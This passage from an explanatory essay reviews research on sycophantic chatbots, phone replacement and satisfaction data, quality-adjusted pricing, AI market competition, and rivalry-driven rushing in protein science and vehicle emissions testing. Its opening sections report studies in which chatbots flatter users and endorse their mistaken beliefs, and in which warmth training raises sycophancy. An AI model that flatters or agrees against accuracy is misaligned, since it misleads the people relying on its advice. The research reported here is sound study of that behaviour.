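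Participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In a 2025 preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In another of the study's experiments, participants read a reply to an imagined conflict. Telling them that an AI rather than a person had written it did not significantly change its influence. Labeling the chatbot as AI would therefore probably do little to protect its users.

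The experiments measured people's intentions after one conversation, and the researchers didn't follow up to see who apologised. The harm was also measured relative to a chatbot that challenged users more. There was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the experiments can't show whether a typical model makes people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own.

Many people do not prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot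 more often called its advice objective.

A developer may also increase sycophancy while trying to improve something else. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after training for a warmer tone. The models answered each question with and without a wrong belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". A question that a model got wrong both times didn't count towards sycophancy, to separate flattery from ignorance. A friendlier manner may help to sell a chatbot, but the title's finding suggests that it could also make the chatbot less accurate.

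*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a race to flatter. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

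The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted the opposite. The chatbot probably had this effect because it also gave people useful information, since it improved their accuracy on questions that had a right answer. Extra sycophancy weakened the effect, but even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't make people significantly more extreme than having no chatbot.

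Users also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that users preferred the more flattering chatbot, but they compared a typical amount of flattery with very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with a lot. Users preferred the typical amount in both studies, so people may like some flattery but find more of it irritating. The topics also differed, and someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want support more than someone choosing investments.

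If users have such a limit, competition would give developers a reason to keep flattery near its present level but little reason to increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

The ratings that developers train on are similarly mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human judgements about AI answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Developers might therefore be able to remove much of the misleading flattery without losing much of users' approval.

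## Sales and survey data on whether buyers of technology ever settle

Most Americans don't replace their phone as soon as a better one appears, which suggests that phones stay good enough for a while, at least for people who could afford to upgrade sooner. Americans now keep a phone for 32 months on average, 10 percent longer than a year earlier, according to a Reviews.org survey covered in *The average smartphone lifespan has jumped 10% year-over-year, reaching 32 months* (Sellers, 2026). *How Long Do American's Keep A Cell Phone* (97.5 WCOS, 2025) reports an average of about 29 months from Reviews.org's 2025 survey of 1,000 adults. BGR's *People Are Keeping Their Smartphones For Longer (For A Good Reason)* gives 22 months for 2016. Reviews.org has published its report only twice, so the 2016 figure presumably comes from another survey, and some of the rise since 2016 may be due to different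 questions.

Other measures give longer replacement times. The insurer Assurant found that devices traded in during 2025 averaged a record 3.88 years old, according to SlashGear's *Why Fewer People Are Upgrading Their Phones To The Newest Model*. Some of those devices may have had more than one owner. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the worldwide replacement rate at 23.7 percent in 2024, or about one new phone every 4.2 years.

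Even phone enthusiasts are upgrading less often. In Android Authority's *Latest reader poll pounds another nail in the annual phone upgrade coffin* (2026), 65.9 percent of 2,270 voters said they go four years or longer between upgrades, and only 4 percent said they upgrade every year. Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence about anyone else.

A minority of buyers upgrade more often than these averages suggest. Allstate Protection Plans (2026), which sells coverage for phones, asked Americans how often they upgrade. The table shows their answers as purchases per year, assuming that people who wait for their phone to break replace it every five years.

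| When people upgrade | Share of people | Assumed wait | Phones bought per year, per 100 people surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within six months | 3% | 6 months | 6 |
| Within a year | 22% | 1 year | 22 |
| Every two years | 27% | 2 years | 13.5 |
| Every three to four years | 23% | 3.5 years | 6.6 |
| When the phone breaks | 21% | 5 years | 4.2 |

The average wait is 33 months, close to the Reviews.org figure. But the quarter of people who upgrade within a year buy just over half of the phones. If the answers are accurate, a phone maker can depend on buyers who never settle, even though most people have settled.

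### Worn batteries and missing discounts

People who wait for their phone to break may have had no complaint about it until then. SlashGear's article mentions two other common reasons for replacing a phone, a battery that no longer holds its charge and the end of software updates. In all three cases, the owner might have been happy with a new copy of the same phone. Sales figures don't distinguish these purchases from those of people who were bored with a good phone.

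In the Allstate survey, battery life overtook price as the biggest influence on which phone people buy. Only 17 percent said AI features had a big influence. However, respondents may like to sound practical, and Allstate, which insures phones, has an interest in reporting that owners want them to last.

People who aren't buying a new phone may also be dissatisfied with the one they have. Reviews.org found that Americans put off upgrades by 12 months beyond their original plans, which means many of them wanted a new phone and went without. KJRH's *Why we're holding onto our smartphones longer than ever* lists the cost of living and high phone prices among the reasons, alongside slower innovation. Sugue (2026), in *Nearly half of Kiwis use phones with faults, survey finds*, reports that 49 percent of people in a New Zealand survey for a mobile operator were using a phone with at least one problem.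 For 22 percent, the phone couldn't reliably last a day on one charge. Younger people, who use their phones more, reported more faults than older people.

A change in how Americans pay for phones could also explain some of the longer waits between upgrades. Mobile operators used to discount phones for customers who signed a contract, typically for two years, and recover the money through monthly bills. Customers could get another discounted phone with their next contract, so they had a reason to upgrade every two years. Aizcorbe, Byrne and Sichel (2019), in *Getting Smart About Phones*, estimate that these discounts were worth $200 to $300 before 2013 and had mostly disappeared by 2018. The average upfront payment for a smartphone rose from $174 in 2010 to $398 in 2017, although the full price fell slightly. Buyers who wanted a new phone as much as before therefore had a reason to wait longer.

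### Satisfaction with phones since 2004

The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which Amazon topped for eight years, has rated mobile phones since 2004. Its researchers email randomly chosen customers and feed their answers into a statistical model. The model estimates satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 100, based on what customers expected, the quality they perceived and whether they thought the product was worth the money.

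The first score was 69, according to the University of Michigan's *Latest increase in ACSI bodes well for economy*. MacSurfer gives the score for 2012, the year the index first rated the iPhone separately. The later scores come from ACSI (2018), the index's *Cell Phones* page, and ACSI (2026).

| Year | Satisfaction with mobile phones |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 69 |
| 2012 | 74 |
| 2018 | 79 |
| 2024 | 81 |
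| 2025 | 78 |
| 2026 | 79 |

Satisfaction rose by 10 points in 22 years, but all of that rise had happened by 2016, when the score was 79. According to the 2018 report, the score stalled partly because expectations were high. That would fit the satisfaction model described earlier, in which each improvement only offsets rising expectations. But the report doesn't test this explanation, and the score could also have stayed flat because the improvements didn't matter much to owners.

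The gap between new and old technology is a better clue. In 2025, satisfaction with phones that could use the fast 5G network fell by 2 percent to 80, while satisfaction with older types fell by 7 percent to 68, according to ACSI's *Cell Phone Satisfaction Hits Decade Low Mark as AI Promises Fall Short*. The older phones still had the features they had when they were new. Their owners may have been comparing them with newer phones, as people in Cho and Johar's experiments compared their returns with the best they could have had. But the older phones were also a year more worn, and some of the happier or richer owners had probably replaced theirs, leaving a less satisfied group.

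ACSI partly blamed the 2025 drop in phone satisfaction on low upgrade rates. That explanation looks weaker after 2026, when people kept their phones even longer but satisfaction rose by a point. The battery life rating rose from 77 to 81 that year.

Newer phones don't always satisfy their owners more. In the 2018 American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), the iPhone 7 Plus scored 85 out of 100, while the more recent iPhone X scored 80. ACSI thought the X's extra features didn't justify its price. But the two models had different buyers, and people who pay for the most expensive phone may be harder to please.

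Customers' expectations can rise more slowly than quality, as satisfaction with American internet providers shows. Providers' ACSI score was 62 in 2018, when more than half of Americans had only one choice of high-speed provider. It was still only 64 in 2022, but reached 73 in 2026. By then, home internet over the 5G network was competing with cable and fibre, and one such service shared the top score. ACSI credits better technology, better service and stronger competition, without separating their effects. But providers started from a low score, and it may be much easier to please people by fixing an unreliable connection than by improving a phone that already works.

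### How to compute a quality-adjusted price

The flat satisfaction scores would be unsurprising if phones had hardly improved. Economists measure improvement by estimating a *quality-adjusted price*, the price of a fixed level of quality as products change.

The simplest method tracks the prices of individual models. Suppose one phone falls from $500 to $470 between two quarters, another falls from $300 to $285, and a new phone comes out at $600. The average price rises from $400 to about $452. But the two phones on sale in both quarters have become 6 and 5 percent cheaper, so this method gives a fall of about 5.5 percent. It leaves out the new phone in its first quarter because there is no earlier price to compare it with. If that phone is exceptionally good value and the older ones don't get cheaper in response, the method doesn't capture the improvement.

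*Hedonic regression* fills this gap by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. The name has nothing to do with hedonic adaptation. Suppose, again with invented prices, that phones differ only in storage:

| Quarter | Storage | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | $400 |
| 1 | 32 GB | $480 |
| 2 | 64 GB | $480 |

In the first quarter, doubling a phone's storage adds 20 percent to its price, so a 64 GB phone would have cost $576. It sells for $480 in the second quarter. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by about 17 percent, even though the price tag is still $480.

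With thousands of prices, economists estimate the same thing through an equation:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(storage) + *d* × *D*

ln is the natural logarithm, and *D* is 0 in the first quarter and 1 in the second. The coefficient *b* measures what buyers pay for storage, and *d* measures the change in price that storage can't explain. In the example, *b* is 0.263 and *d* is −0.182, so the price fell 17 percent after accounting for storage.

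Aizcorbe and colleagues applied this method to 1,294 phone models sold in the United States from early 2010 to early 2018. Their equation also included screen size, camera resolution, processor speed, manufacturer, operating system and network generation. They ran a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring quarters because the value of a feature changes, as when a 3G phone goes from advanced to old-fashioned once 4G arrives. They gave more weight to models that brought in more revenue, then linked the 32 quarterly changes into one series.

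| Method | Average change in price per year |
|---|---|
| Average price, with no adjustment for quality | −0.8% |
| Following individual models, weighted by revenue | −10.0% |
| Following individual models, unweighted | −19.3% |
| Hedonic regression (the researchers' preferred estimate) | −15.5% |

If prices adjusted for quality fell 15.5 percent a year, a smartphone that cost $500 in early 2010 would have an equivalent costing about $130 eight years later, compared with about $215 if they fell 10 percent a year. Much of the difference between the two methods that follow individual models comes from one large manufacturer, which released few models and cut their prices slowly. The exact rate is therefore debatable, but all three adjusted estimates show rapid improvement. Between 2010 and 2017, the average smartphone's storage grew from 7 to 56 gigabytes, its camera resolution rose from 4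 to 10 megapixels, and its working memory increased tenfold.

This happened while fewer companies were taking more of the revenue. Aizcorbe and colleagues report that a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, rose from 0.16 in 2010 to 0.44 in 2017. The measure equals 1 for a monopoly, and 0.44 is about the level of a market with two or three equal firms. Yet quality-adjusted prices fell faster from 2014 to 2017 than from 2011 to 2013. As in the simulated processor market without AMD, improvement didn't depend on having many rivals, though cheaper components or lower profit margins could also explain the faster fall.

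### Better phones and flat scores

Combining the preferred estimate with the small fall in average prices implies that the quality of the average phone more than tripled in eight years. Strikingly little of that improvement appears in the satisfaction scores, which rose from about 75 in 2011 to 79 in 2018. However, the two series use different units, and satisfaction could not have tripled on a scale that stops at 100.

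Part of the explanation may be that owners judge phones partly on features the regression leaves out. The regression includes storage, but it captures battery life and durability only where they vary with the manufacturer or operating system. Battery life was the lowest-rated part of owning a phone in 2018, and its rating had risen only from 72 to 77 in five years.

The regression also measures what people pay for a feature, whether or not they use it. Someone who buys 256 gigabytes of storage and fills 40 has paid for quality they don't use. If many buyers are like that, more storage won't make them happier, and they may prefer a phone that lasts longer or costs less.

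Buyers can still gain a lot. If somebody paid $500 for an average phone in 2010, and that was the most they would pay, their consumer surplus was zero. If they could buy the same quality for $130 in 2018, their surplus would rise to $370, even if they rated both phones the same. The gain might be smaller in practice, because a phone of 2010 quality may no longer run the apps its owner needs. A Federal Reserve research note (2019) reports that Byrne and Corrado estimate substantial gains to consumers from phones and the services around them.

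Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether customers will leave. In 2018, internet service shared last place among all the industries ACSI rated, yet customers with only one provider available could hardly drop it without losing fast internet at home. Landline telephones scored 70, well above internet service, but nearly half of American households had given them up for mobile phones. Customers could be satisfied with their landlines and still drop them, because mobile phones already did the same job.

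### The conditions for settling

Buyers seem to settle when their product does everything they currently want, keeps working and still gets updates, and when they think a better one isn't worth its price. A new app, a network upgrade or a price cut can unsettle them even if the product and their temperament stay the same.

People may also be satisfied with one feature and still want more of another. Phone owners gave making calls a score of 86 in 2026, among the highest of any feature, so a phone that made calls slightly easier would have little appeal. Many more would notice a battery that lasted two days. Phone makers have started to compete on how long a phone will last, and Android Authority reports that some now promise up to seven years of software support, even on mid-range models. Motorola's satisfaction score rose 4 percent in 2018 because of its inexpensive phones. When phones are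 already fast enough for buyers, a firm can still attract them with a tougher phone or a lower price, so firms may keep competing without making the most advanced phones much better.

Most phone owners therefore do settle, for years at a time. But phone makers still have to compete for them. When someone's battery fails after four years, they compare the phones then on sale, and may switch to a rival brand even if they were happy with their old phone until it failed.

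## Market data on how far customers drive the pace of AI

A new phone costs hundreds of dollars, which is one reason owners settle for the old one. Trying a new AI model costs much less. A subscriber may find it in the same app, and a software company may need to change only a line of code. If people always want something better, they can easily act on that in the AI market.

Evidence that customers are demanding wouldn't prove that they set the pace of AI, since developers may be hurrying for other reasons and finding buyers afterwards.

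### Seven weeks at the top

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leader changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

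In some of the 17 changes of model, a developer probably overtook its own earlier model. Epoch AI also lists the record-setting *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On that list, OpenAI's o1 follows its o1-mini, and its o3-pro follows its o3.

Frequent changes in which model leads also show only that the top models are close together, not that they are improving quickly. The top score is a better measure of speed, and it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

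Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about the same 8 points, or four months on average since January 2026. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon face one of similar quality that anyone can download. Customers could then get the same quality for less, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep improving its model even if their standards never rise.

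### Cheaper tokens and longer requests

Everyone who has measured the price of AI has found a rapid fall, but their estimates differ widely. The last column below gives them as yearly rates.

| Estimate | What it follows | Reported fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* | Cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | 1,000-fold in two years | 97% |
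| Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* | Models about as good as GPT-4 | About 90% in 16 months | 82% |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) | Tokens from cheap models | Half every 1.10 years | 47% |
| *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Tokens from mid-priced models | Half every 1.55 years | 36% |

The first estimate always uses the cheapest model on sale at a given test score, so one unusually cheap model can change it. The last two follow price tiers instead. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* also finds that prices for the most expensive models haven't fallen as steadily, because reasoning models sell at a large premium. Still, even a 36 percent annual decline is more than twice the quality-adjusted decline in smartphone prices.

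Buyers have responded to falling AI prices partly by moving to more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price people paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Over the same year, the median score of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index whose best model scored a little over 0.7. In a 2026 successor paper for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis write that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", a passage quoted in the German newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

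The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average request grew from about 1,500 tokens of input and 150 of output to more than 6,000 and 400. At $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, the cost of a request would rise from about 0.2 cents to 0.7 cents. Customers' bills can therefore rise even as the price of achieving a fixed test score falls sharply.

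Both could be right, because a longer request is often for a bigger job, such as checking a whole program instead of a few lines. A fair comparison would give old and new models the same job and count everything each one uses, including in failed attempts.

### Upgrading without leaving

The usage figures come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. For *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected OpenRouter's daily figures from January to April 2025. These figures are heavily skewed towards programming and chat with fictional characters, and they leave out people who use ChatGPT directly.

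When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, customers quickly moved to it from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of rival models from OpenAI and DeepSeek didn't visibly fall. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released the same month, gained many users without an obvious drop in the use of other models.

In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 by 72.9 to 60.4 percent on a coding test and cost less than half as much per token of input. Customers still used Claude more. This may be partly because Google limited use of the early free version. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may suit programmers in ways the test doesn't measure, or may have a stronger brand.

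Demirer and colleagues extended this work to all of 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of all use on OpenRouter, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point.

Growth in the market explains much of this turnover, even when customers don't leave for a rival. According to Fradkin, daily use of OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion in three months. Suppose a developer starts with 25 of the 50 billion. If its customers all stay and use exactly as much as before, but all the new business goes to other developers, its share falls from 50 to about 10 percent.

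Large firms seem to behave similarly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports, second-hand, that only 11 percent of corporate teams changed AI supplier in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Customers sometimes upgrade because developers retire old models, though, rather than because they are dissatisfied.

Many customers can switch easily because they already use several models. Fradkin found that users of the same coding app often chose different models, though this may only mean that each user has a different favourite. Demirer and colleagues tracked individual firms through the records of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In mid-2025 about half of those firms used more than one model in a month, up from a quarter two years earlier, yet most of them still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their use. They seem to be trying out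 alternatives more than dividing their work among models. However, Azure offered few closed models besides OpenAI's at the time, which limited its customers' choice.

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, grouped users by the month they first used a model and tracked how many kept using it. Most soon left, but some early groups stayed longer. For example, about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month. The researchers compare this to Cinderella's slipper. In their account, when a new model is the first to do a difficult job well, customers who need that job done build their systems around the model and stay.

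The high departure rates are weaker evidence of restlessness than they seem, because someone who moves from Claude 4 to Claude 4.5 counts as having left Claude 4. The slipper theory is also an after-the-fact interpretation. The researchers saw only how much people used each model, not what they asked it, so they couldn't check whether the loyal users had harder jobs.

### How much price matters

Usage seems to respond very little to price in one study and a great deal in another. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But better models cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price, so this result doesn't show that customers care little about it.

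Demirer and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. A seller whose price was 10 percent lower served about 11 to 12 percent more tokens. This comparison probably exaggerates how much customers care about price, since they get the same model from any seller, and OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers.

Neither figure shows how much total use would grow if every model became cheaper. Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run response to be smaller than the one they measured, but note that firms may take years to find uses for cheap AI.

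### Programmers want more and translators have enough

Most customers don't use the best model available. In December 2025, the best scored above 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, but about 90 percent of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The average differed by job:

| Job | Average score of the models in use |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
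| Translation | 0.32 |

Translators paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while people working on search-engine rankings paid $1.40. Customers with simple jobs seem to settle for a model that is good enough, as many phone owners do with their phones. Programmers were among the quickest to adopt new models.

Programming grew from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The rise in the median score from 0.30 to 0.44 could therefore reflect programmers' larger share of the traffic, even if no individual customer became more demanding.

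Customers also consider more than price and test scores when they choose a model. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same score, yet their share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December. Buyers may trust closed models more, or value qualities that tests don't measure. Either way, a developer can keep some of its customers after a competitor offers the same score for less.

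### Which customers bring the money

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, about half of it on applications. Anthropic's share of what they spent on language models grew from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Programmers probably account for much of Anthropic's gain. Aubakirova and colleagues found that Anthropic's models received more than 60 percent of spending on programming on OpenRouter for most of the study period.

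The Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, surveyed firms about all their AI spending. The firms spent $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, which would come to about $280 billion across the private sector. Only some of that will reach frontier developers.

Consumers get a lot of value from chatbots, but it is very unevenly spread. *What is Generative AI Worth?* used online experiments with representative samples of American adults to measure how much chatbot users would have to be paid to give up chatbots for a month.

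| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median user | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Half of users would give up chatbots for about $11 a month or less, which is below the $20 a typical subscription costs. The average is much higher because a minority would need hundreds of dollars. Most subscription revenue presumably comes from that minority, who may be as hard to satisfy as the people who buy a new phone every year.

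The rising values count against the idea that people simply tire of AI. They don't rule out hedonic adaptation, because people can become less impressed with a chatbot even as they rely on it more. The two surveys also can't separate the effect of better models from that of new habits. And they measure the value of having any chatbot at all, which is much larger than the difference in value between the best chatbot and the second best.

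### Investors, governments and the prize for being first

Customer spending still falls far short of the cost of developing AI. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, a podcast interview, Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion of spending to scale up AI over five years, or about $1.4 trillion a year, which is over 12 times as much. Both numbers are rough, and one covers a past year while the other is a forecast, but errors of a factor of two wouldn't close the gap.

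Investors have to cover the difference for now, and they will want their money back. Mills reported in September 2026, before Anthropic's listing, that OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Investors are betting on future customers, so the demand they expect still matters.

Current pricing fits this account. The economists at the Toulouse School of Economics note that developers charge the same rate per token however much a customer buys. In their model, a firm charges this way when it wants to maximise the total value of its service rather than its immediate profit, which suggests that developers are putting growth first. But competition and falling costs could also explain much of the fall in prices.

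Under the slipper theory, the first model to do a job keeps the customers who have that job. This gives labs a reason to want to be first even if some customers stop looking for something better once a model meets their needs. In Gan's model, a prize for finishing first is enough to keep labs racing, even without customers along the way.

Governments also want to be ahead. Mills quotes a post in which President Trump repeated that he wouldn't slow AI down and wrote, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. If fear of China drove American developers, they should speed up when the gap narrows. But Chinese firms also compete for customers with cheap open-weight models, so American developers could be speeding up for commercial reasons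 too.

Customers and investors influence how fast developers want to move, but developers can also increase their capacity to move quickly by using AI in their own research. These effects are hard to separate because a model that writes good code both sells well and helps its developer build the next one. A developer might therefore improve its coding model just as quickly without customer demand.

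### Evidence that would separate the causes

The data suggest that customers leave a developer that falls behind for many months, but they don't explain why developers rush to regain the lead within weeks. The release of Claude 3.7 didn't visibly take customers from OpenAI. Demirer and colleagues also found that total use of OpenRouter kept growing at about the same rate after most big releases. The main exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, and Aubakirova and colleagues mention that xAI gave its models away for a time.

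A sudden change that affects only one cause would be more informative. If a developer lost a large customer but kept its funding, and its research continued at the same speed, that would suggest that investors or the prize drive the pace. A slowdown after its funding dried up, while sales kept growing, would suggest the same. Researchers would need several such cases, because a single developer might slow down for technical reasons.

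The most direct evidence would be how developers divide their computing power between serving customers and training new models. If a developer without enough for both limited paying customers to protect research, that would suggest it cares more about future models than about today's sales, though it might be building those models for future customers. If it also kept its best models for internal use long after they were ready to sell, customer demand would be an even less likely explanation for its speed.

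## Studies of rivalry and safety in other industries

No one can observe how the past few years of AI would have gone with fewer developers, but researchers in some older fields have compared people who faced strong competition with people who faced little. Biologists racing for credit seem to produce worse work, and garages competing for customers seem to pass more cars that should fail inspection. But among software makers, rivalry may encourage safety.

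### The race to solve a protein

A protein is a chain of small molecules folded into a complicated shape, which biologists need to know to understand what the protein does. The first team to publish the shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) studied these races in *Race to the Bottom* to measure how racing affects the quality of scientific work.

Most teams use X-ray crystallography. A scientist grows crystals of the protein by trial and error, fires X-rays at them and records how the rays scatter. She then builds a model of where the atoms are and adjusts it until she thinks it fits the data well enough. Growing better crystals and adjusting the model more carefully both take time.

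Nearly all teams have to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began in 1971. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, so scientists can't flatter their own work. Hill and Stein combined three of them:

- how fine a detail the X-ray data show
- how well the model fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it
- how much of the protein bends at unrealistic angles

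Their theory is about when to stop. Quality, *Q*, rises with the time spent, *m*, but more and more slowly. The scientist doesn't know whether a rival is working on the same protein or how far the rival has got. Let *g* be the chance that there is a rival, *k* the runner-up's credit as a share of the winner's, and *r* the rate at which she discounts later rewards. If the rival is equally likely to have started at any time up to *D* years before or after her, the model implies that she should stop when:

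*Q*′/*Q* = *r* + *g*(1 − *k*) / (*D*[2 − *g*(1 − *k*)])

The left side is the percentage gain in quality from working a little longer. The right side is the cost of the delay, and its second part is the credit she can expect to lose to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *Q* = 1 − e^(−*m*), *r* is 10 percent a year, the runner-up gets half the credit and *D* is one year:

| Chance of a rival | Time spent | Quality, as a share of the best possible |
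|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 months | 91% |
| 50% | 20 months | 80% |
| 90% | 15 months | 72% |

The formula doesn't include the protein's importance, so without rivals a scientist would spend as long on a famous protein as on an obscure one. In the model, she rushes the famous one only because it attracts more competitors, and as a result scientists do their worst work on the proteins that matter most to science.

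To test this, Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures that were the first of their kind. They estimated each protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper on its structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

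Among university and industry scientists, about 10 percent of the important proteins had two teams racing to solve them, compared with 6 percent of the unimportant ones. Teams went from the X-ray session to the deposit about two and a half months faster for important proteins, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

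### Is rushing the cause?

The difficulty of solving important proteins seems to explain only a small part of the gap in quality. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts its quality, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. The gap also doesn't seem to arise just because careless scientists are drawn to famous proteins. Among projects led by the same person, the important ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, though the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

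Their most useful comparison is with structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that set out to map a wide variety of proteins and have less reason to race. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, while other scientists published on 83 percent of theirs. If important proteins are harder to map in some way the data don't capture, they should be harder for both kinds of team.

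Structural genomics groups and scientists competing for credit produced work of similar quality on unimportant proteins. Quality fell for both as the proteins became more important, but it fell about 0.4 standard deviations more for the scientists competing for credit. Competition also appeared to shorten important projects by more than four months. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate because the structural genomics groups may feel some competition too.

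The measure of time is weaker than the measure of quality because it leaves out growing the crystals, often the slowest step, and includes writing a paper. Structural genomics groups finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they often skipped the paper, so finishing quickly doesn't always mean the work was careless.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with others. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, although they were no more complex. The estimates imply that this extra competition shortened projects by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes that human proteins don't differ from others in any other way that affects quality.

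After adjusting for size, structures that actually ended in a race were no worse than the rest, which seems to contradict the theory. The researchers argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that a recorded race is a poor measure of that fear. This is reasonable, but it means the case for the theory depends on indirect comparisons.

A survey experiment gives more direct evidence that competition leads scientists to rush their work. Hill and Stein asked scientists in several fields to imagine a project and randomly varied how competitive it seemed. Those whose project seemed very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers were about an imagined project, but because the level of competition was randomly assigned, the difficulty of the work can't explain the difference.

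The lower quality can matter outside the laboratory, because a blurred structure may be enough to explain what a protein does but not to design a drug around it. About 35 percent of the structures from university and industry scientists missed a proposed threshold for drug design on one measure, and 45 percent missed it on another.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by doing a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that a typical one cost $120,000 and that the total since 1971 was $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion with a wider range of costs. These totals cover the cost of redoing the work and don't subtract whatever science gained from having the first, rougher structures sooner.

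AI developers can also release a product early and improve it later. This works well for problems like an awkward chat window, but less well when the early version can do damage that later updates can't undo.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Users of a poor protein structure have a reason to want a better one, but a customer in vehicle testing may prefer a bad test. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested, mostly at private garages. A driver whose car pollutes too much would still like it to pass, while the people living along the road breathe the exhaust.

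*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price. But they had good reason to keep customers happy, because a regular customer's repairs were worth far more than the fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

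For cars made since 1996, the inspector reads faults from the car's computer. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the computer's memory, but this also resets self-checks that finish only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed cars from model years 1996 to 2000 to pass with two unfinished checks, but allowed newer cars only one. That made it easier to get an older car through before the fault reappeared.

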